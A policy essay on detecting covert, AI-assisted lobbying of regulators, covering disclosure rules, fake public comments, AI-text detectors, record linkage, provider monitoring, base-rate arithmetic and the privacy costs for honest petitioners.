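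A consultancy can reasonably object that publishing its scores would reveal trade secrets, since it sells these estimates of each official's influence, but trade secrecy is not a good reason to withhold the client's name. Publishing the scores might also make things worse, because other lobbyists would then know which official to press. As a compromise on financial disclosure, the EU's advertising rules let providers give ranges instead of exact amounts when they answer requests.

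The burden on small groups depends on how much detail the form requires. GAO asked 95 lobbyists about the current US lobbying reports, and 85 found them very or somewhat easy to complete. But all of them had already registered, and listing every contact would take longer. Minimum spending levels protect the smallest groups. A lobbying firm doesn't have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends no more than $16,000. These limits made sense when serious campaigns needed many staff. A language model can now read the documents and draft the letters for very little money, so a limit based on the number of officials contacted might work better.

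Rules that are too demanding can also reduce transparency. Before the EU's advertising rules took effect, publishers complained that they lacked the technical means to comply (Euronews, 2025), and Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU. Monitoring in Hungary by the rights group Liberties found that political advertisements still got through under other labels, and suggested that campaigning was moving to less transparent channels. Lobbyists could similarly avoid a heavy reporting duty by working through people who don't have to register.

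In 2026, legislators concentrated on AI-generated comments, with California's SB 1159 the clearest example. Under any rule that depends on whether AI wrote a message, a company can deny using AI, as the campaign company did with the Southern California emails. The board also couldn't tell from a label who paid. Requiring a platform that sends comments in bulk to name its client and keep proof of each sender's consent would address forgery and hidden sponsorship, whether the text came from a person, a template or a language model.

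A disclosure duty that applied only to people who model stakeholders with AI would miss a consultant who uses a spreadsheet and a lobbyist who tracks support in her head, and it would give both an advantage over rivals who use AI. A duty to report contacts, clients and aims would cover all of them, and regulators would not have to decide what counts as a model.

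## How steering could be detected

A duty to report contacts, clients and aims has no effect on people who ignore it unless someone can catch them. Catching them depends on which parts of a campaign leave a record.

| Step | Possible trace | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring actors and running the model | Spreadsheets, prompts, forecasts | The user, and the AI provider if there is one |
| Sending messages | Emails, comments, sender details | The institution |
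| Meeting officials | Diaries, visitor logs | Both sides, and sometimes the public |
| Paying consultants or front groups | Contracts, bank transfers | The payer, the payee and their banks |
| Changing the agenda | Drafts, minutes | The institution |

The modelling itself is the hardest part to find. The law professor Bridget Dooling describes a related problem in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). US agencies now use AI to write regulations, but anyone who wants to challenge improper use has to know which regulations it was used for, and the agencies don't disclose this. Outsiders can at least examine the published text of a regulation, whereas a stakeholder model adds no text to the decision. A senator who gets a visit from a lobbyist can't tell whether the lobbyist chose her using software or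 a hunch.

### Asking the supposed senders

The simplest check is to ask people whether they sent the messages that carry their names. The largest test was *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), for which the US Government Accountability Office sampled comments that ten federal agencies received between 2013 and 2017 and emailed a two-question survey to the people named on them. Depending on the agency, 48 to 87 per cent confirmed that they had sent the comment, and 5 to 30 per cent said they hadn't.

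Those comments predate language models that could write a convincing letter, so false names are an old problem. A denial doesn't prove that a comment was forged, because the person may have forgotten clicking a button on a campaign's website years earlier. GAO also couldn't reach commenters who had left no email address, who were the majority at eight of the ten agencies. US law doesn't require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify their identities.

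Asking people whether they sent the comments submitted in their names works better soon after the comments arrive, and it needs enough replies. The Southern California regulator contacted 172 people and got five replies. At that rate, it would have had to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies. If the people who answered were typical, that would be enough to estimate the share who denied sending a comment to within about ten percentage points. The regulator had received more than 20,000 emails, so it could have contacted that many people.

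A version that takes less work relies on complaints. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* that agencies let people flag comments someone else filed in their names and request the comments' removal. This helps only people who happen to look. Neither version catches a campaign whose signatories are real and willing but don't know who paid for it.

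### Matching texts

Software can also look for messages that came from the same source. One common method splits each message into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs two messages share by the number of different runs in the pair. If two messages have 200 runs each and share 150, the pair has 250 different runs and a similarity of 150/250, or 0.6. The software then groups messages whose similarity is above a threshold.

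Looking for repeated wording worked well on the comments that the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Pew Research Center calculated that seven texts made up 38 per cent of all submissions. Most of the machine-made comments repeated a base text with a few words swapped, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020), so researchers could separate them from the rest fairly easily.

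Duplicate comments do not prove fraud, since a petition website produces thousands of identical comments from people who mean what they signed. The campaign group Fight for the Future complained in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that Pew's analysis had lumped genuine grassroots advocacy together with malicious manipulation. The group was on one side of the dispute, but its point is sound.

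The best evidence comes from Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure*, which used plagiarism-detection methods to match millions of comments on US rules from 2005 to 2020 to the campaigns that produced them. Public interest groups had mobilised most of the comments, and 100 organisations accounted for more than 80 per cent. Campaigns that faked grassroots support were rare, though some may have gone uncounted because a front group that hides its sponsor well can pass for a public interest group. A regulator that treated matching text as a sign of fraud would still mostly accuse members of ordinary advocacy groups.

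Text matching will also find less as comments become more varied. Agencies already group comments by similarity so they can respond to every significant point, and a Brookings article on "robotic rulemaking" warns that AI-written comments will strain those tools. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to sort comments by the issues they raise and to flag near-duplicates submitted by one organisation, but it doesn't test the idea. Grouping by meaning would also put together comments from people who agree but have no connection to each other.

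### Recognising AI-written text

Detectors of AI writing have become very good. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Pangram, a specialised detector whose maker employs one of the researchers. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did about as well for $27 per 1,000 documents, so checking 20,000 emails of similar length would cost about $540.

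The blogger Wheeler (2026) argues that a detector's overall accuracy means little, because nobody knows how much of a real collection of texts is AI-written. Users need to know how often the detector flags human writing as AI-written and how often it misses AI-written text. Results from Epoch AI, a Pew Research Center study of web pages, and BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), which summarises University of Chicago research, show how much the rate of false alarms varies.

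| Source | Detector | Text tested | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9,687 human documents in English | 0.01% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | The same | 0% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram, GPTZero | 495 human passages from before 2022 | 0% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | The same | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | Open Pangram | .com pages saved in January 2021 | 1.09% |
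| BFI | Open-source detectors | Human text of several kinds | Up to 78% |

The Pew figure is based on the assumption that people wrote nearly all web text in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. The figure is about 100 times the rate for Gemini, so an agency can't apply one tool's figure to another.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that one detector's false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were counted as detections. Commercial detectors also lose accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, and many emails to regulators are that short.

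In Epoch's harder test, the three detectors also missed 10 to 18 per cent of AI passages. The best model in the study by Desai and colleagues recognised AI prose 81 per cent of the time when a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the text.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't find steering, because honest people use AI too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 18 per cent of the text in complaints to a US consumer finance regulator was probably AI-assisted by late 2024. If the same share of 20,000 genuine residents used AI to write to a regulator, a perfect detector would flag about 3,600 of them.

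Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that the AI-text detector Pangram classified 131 of 144 comments in two recent FCC proceedings as fully human and only two as fully AI. Most of the comments came from companies and trade groups, so the result is weak evidence about mass campaigns. Claude wrote the post, and the institute disclosed this at the top, making it an example of AI text used without deception.

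### Following money and meetings

Record linkage means matching names and dates across separate files, such as lobbying returns, donation records and officials' diaries. An investigator might find that a trade group hired a lobbying firm in March, that the firm's partners donated to a committee member in April, and that the member proposed an amendment in May.

The main difficulty is ruling out coincidence. If the firm gives to 40 of 100 senators, there is a 40 per cent chance that it has given to any particular one, pivotal or not. In the Southern California case, a lobbying firm connects Klink, the consultant behind the emails, with the gas company's parent, but the lobbying firm has more than 100 clients, so a link to some interested company was likely in almost any energy dispute.

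Investigators with legal powers can find more. New York's attorney general traced $4.2 million from Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, to 8.5 million fake comments, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The coalition had hired companies that were supposed to recruit real commenters with prizes such as gift cards. Payment records don't exist for every fake campaign. The same investigation found that one college student had sent 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names, without being paid by a client.

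Detecting fraud doesn't help much when the officials making the decision favor the result. The FCC approved the repeal of net neutrality rules on party lines in December 2017, although the fraud in the public comments was already becoming clear, as the political science site Good Authority points out. The New York attorney general's report on the fraud appeared in May 2021, more than three years after the vote.

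### What AI providers can see

A company that runs a language model can see users' instructions, which regulators don't have. It could see someone use one account to upload a committee's voting records, ask which member would be easiest to persuade, and then request letters from 200 invented residents. The company could detect the deception from that last request, before anyone receives a letter.

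Providers look for patterns across accounts as well as single bad requests. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses AI to summarise conversations and group them by topic so that staff can see patterns without reading each one. Anthropic said Clio had helped find a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules. The same approach might reveal 50 accounts that all write to one regulator. Providers have found political targeting before, as when OpenAI discovered the letter to a US senator.

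No provider appears to have published how often such monitoring catches covert lobbying or mistakenly flags honest lobbyists. Errors seem likely, since summarising a hearing or drafting a letter to a minister is normal work. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and in commercial cases the suspect is a paying customer. Monitoring also misses models that run on the user's own computer.

The records are sensitive because one provider could hold the private strategies of the car maker, the environmental groups and the ministry they are lobbying. A government with easy access could learn its opponents' plans, so a request for the records should require a court order and a specific suspicion.

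### What a flag is worth

Most decisions probably involve no covert steering, so any of these methods can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 decisions involve covert steering, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. The test would flag 16 decisions correctly and 49 wrongly.

- Of the 20 steered decisions, it flags 16 and misses four.
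- Of the 980 honest decisions, it flags 49.

The test produces 65 flags, of which 16 are real, or about one in four. An agency that treated each flag as a finding would make a false accusation about three times out of four, even with a test that most people would call good.

The flag is still informative. Before the test, any given decision had a 2 per cent chance of being steered, and after a flag the chance is about 25 per cent. That is a good reason to ask the senders, request the contracts and talk to the officials, but nowhere near enough to overturn a decision or name a culprit. The general formula, with b for the share of decisions that are steered, t for the share of those that the test catches and f for the false alarm rate, is

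chance that a flagged decision is steered = bt ÷ [bt + (1 − b)f]

The answer depends heavily on b, which nobody knows.

| Steered decisions per 1,000 | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A second test with the same error rates would leave about 13 real cases and two or three false ones, so roughly 84 per cent of the remaining flags would be right, but it would also miss three more real cases. The improvement requires the two tests to make unrelated mistakes. A sender survey and a payment record probably do, but two text detectors that read the same emails may both misclassify them because of the same odd phrasing.

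### What an institution can do for itself

An institution could check for steering without waiting for an outside investigation, by running a stakeholder model on its own pending decision and watching for pressure on the pivotal actors. This is only a proposal, and there seems to be no public record of an institution using a stakeholder model for this purpose.

The car-emissions case suggests that self-modelling is probably better for choosing which decisions to protect than which people. Under the weighted median, every one of the ten states was pivotal. Any of the seven that wanted less than ten years could have lengthened the delay to ten by switching, and France, Italy or the UK could each have cut it to four. A list of pivotal states would not have helped the chair choose whom to watch, but it would have shown the chair that the decision was fragile. Where one side has a comfortable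 majority, no single switch changes the outcome, so the staff can focus on other decisions.

This method also creates a file that lobbyists would want and that a chair could use to influence the members. An auditor or ethics office could hold the file more safely and delete the scores after the vote.

Contact logs are an established tool. The FCC, for example, requires people who lobby its staff in person on most contested rules to file a summary of the meeting, usually within two business days, so opponents can often respond before the vote. Such a log wouldn't have helped with the flood of comments, which were submitted through the public comment process.

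Agenda logs are rarer. Minutes generally record that the order of business changed but not who asked for the change. Adding that person's name and reason would take very little effort and would give anyone who later suspected manipulation a place to start investigating. The record would still omit an outsider who had privately persuaded the chair, unless the chair mentioned it.

Some courts have for years required people who supply evidence to disclose its source. Outside groups that file briefs with the US Supreme Court must state whether a party's lawyer wrote any part of the brief and who else helped pay for it. They don't have to disclose money from their own members, so the statement doesn't always identify the real sponsor. Regulators could require the same disclosure from anyone who submits a study or a cost estimate. At present, even collecting the evidence takes a lot of work. *Honest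 Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how comments bring evidence to regulators, collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI and needed freedom of information requests for 146 that weren't public.

Agencies can also make the number of comments less influential. US law doesn't require them to weigh it, and large numbers are becoming less remarkable. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that published comments on the main federal website rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, and that very large responses are becoming more frequent. But officials sometimes use the totals as political cover, and elected boards may care about them a great deal.

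Detecting steering from public comments requires accurate comment totals. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that figure to the official count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test in which the count for one proposal rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a rule about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The GSA has since removed the question from the form.

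Reviewing decisions afterwards would help estimate the unknown in the base-rate formula, if reviewers picked some decisions at random instead of only those that looked suspicious. The sample would have to be large, because if 20 in every 1,000 decisions were steered, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 13 per cent of the time. GAO's survey of commenters came close to this approach for one kind of deception, but it was a single study, and routine reviews of whole decisions remain a proposal.

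### When steering looks like advocacy

Two campaigns might both seek a ten-year delay in the emission standards. Both find that Ireland is pivotal and send its government accurate letters, and a drivers' association writes in support of each the same week. The association acted on its own in one campaign, but the car maker secretly paid it in the other. Investigators could tell the campaigns apart using bank records, but not by analysing the text, timing or choice of target, which are identical in both.

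A detector that looks for coordination or unusual skill can't reliably distinguish steering from competent advocacy, because competent advocates are also coordinated and skilled, and more computing power won't fix that. Investigators do better to ask factual questions: whether the people named on letters agreed to send them, who paid for the campaign, and whether its figures are true. Each of these questions concerns deception, hidden sponsorship or payment, and an innocent campaign can clear itself by answering them.

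Some steering that people dislike will never count as a detection. For example, a company could use a private model to choose ten officials, write each one a truthful letter under its own name and pay nobody. An investigator would have nothing to find. If the public wants to know about such contacts, they need to be disclosed, because a better detector would not reveal them. Hidden sponsorship can also be innocent, since donors to an unpopular cause may have good reason to fear retaliation. An auditor who can see the donors' names in confidence could check for a concealed client without publishing the list.

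### Privacy and honest petitioners

Tools that recognise machine writing can also identify people. In a study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 was given only the text of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine learning conference and identified who wrote 55 per cent of them. It succeeded only with people whose writing it had probably seen in training. Most residents who write to a regulator have published very little, so they are much less exposed than an engineer with a well-known blog who anonymously criticises her employer's pollution record. An agency that ran every comment through such a model, even just to check for AI writing, would have a tool that could identify her.

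Defences against AI text can also keep people out. *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (TheStory.ie, 2026) reports that an Irish office that hears appeals about access to environmental information stopped accepting them by email after a run of long, error-filled submissions. The office now accepts appeals only through a web form or by post, although it had no evidence of automated appeals. Staff worried about accessibility and about people who aren't "tech savvy", and one pointed out that anybody could paste AI text into the form.

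Deleting suspect comments would be worse than asking senders whether they wrote them, because people who use AI to write in a second language or to cope with a disability would lose their say without knowing it. Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues warn in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking* that using AI to remove comments may threaten the legitimacy of the process. Sender checks can still frighten people, since being asked "Did you write this?" in an official letter may seem like an accusation. A regulator can reduce the harm by contacting a random sample, keeping every comment on the record in the meantime, and not telling the board members whom it contacted.
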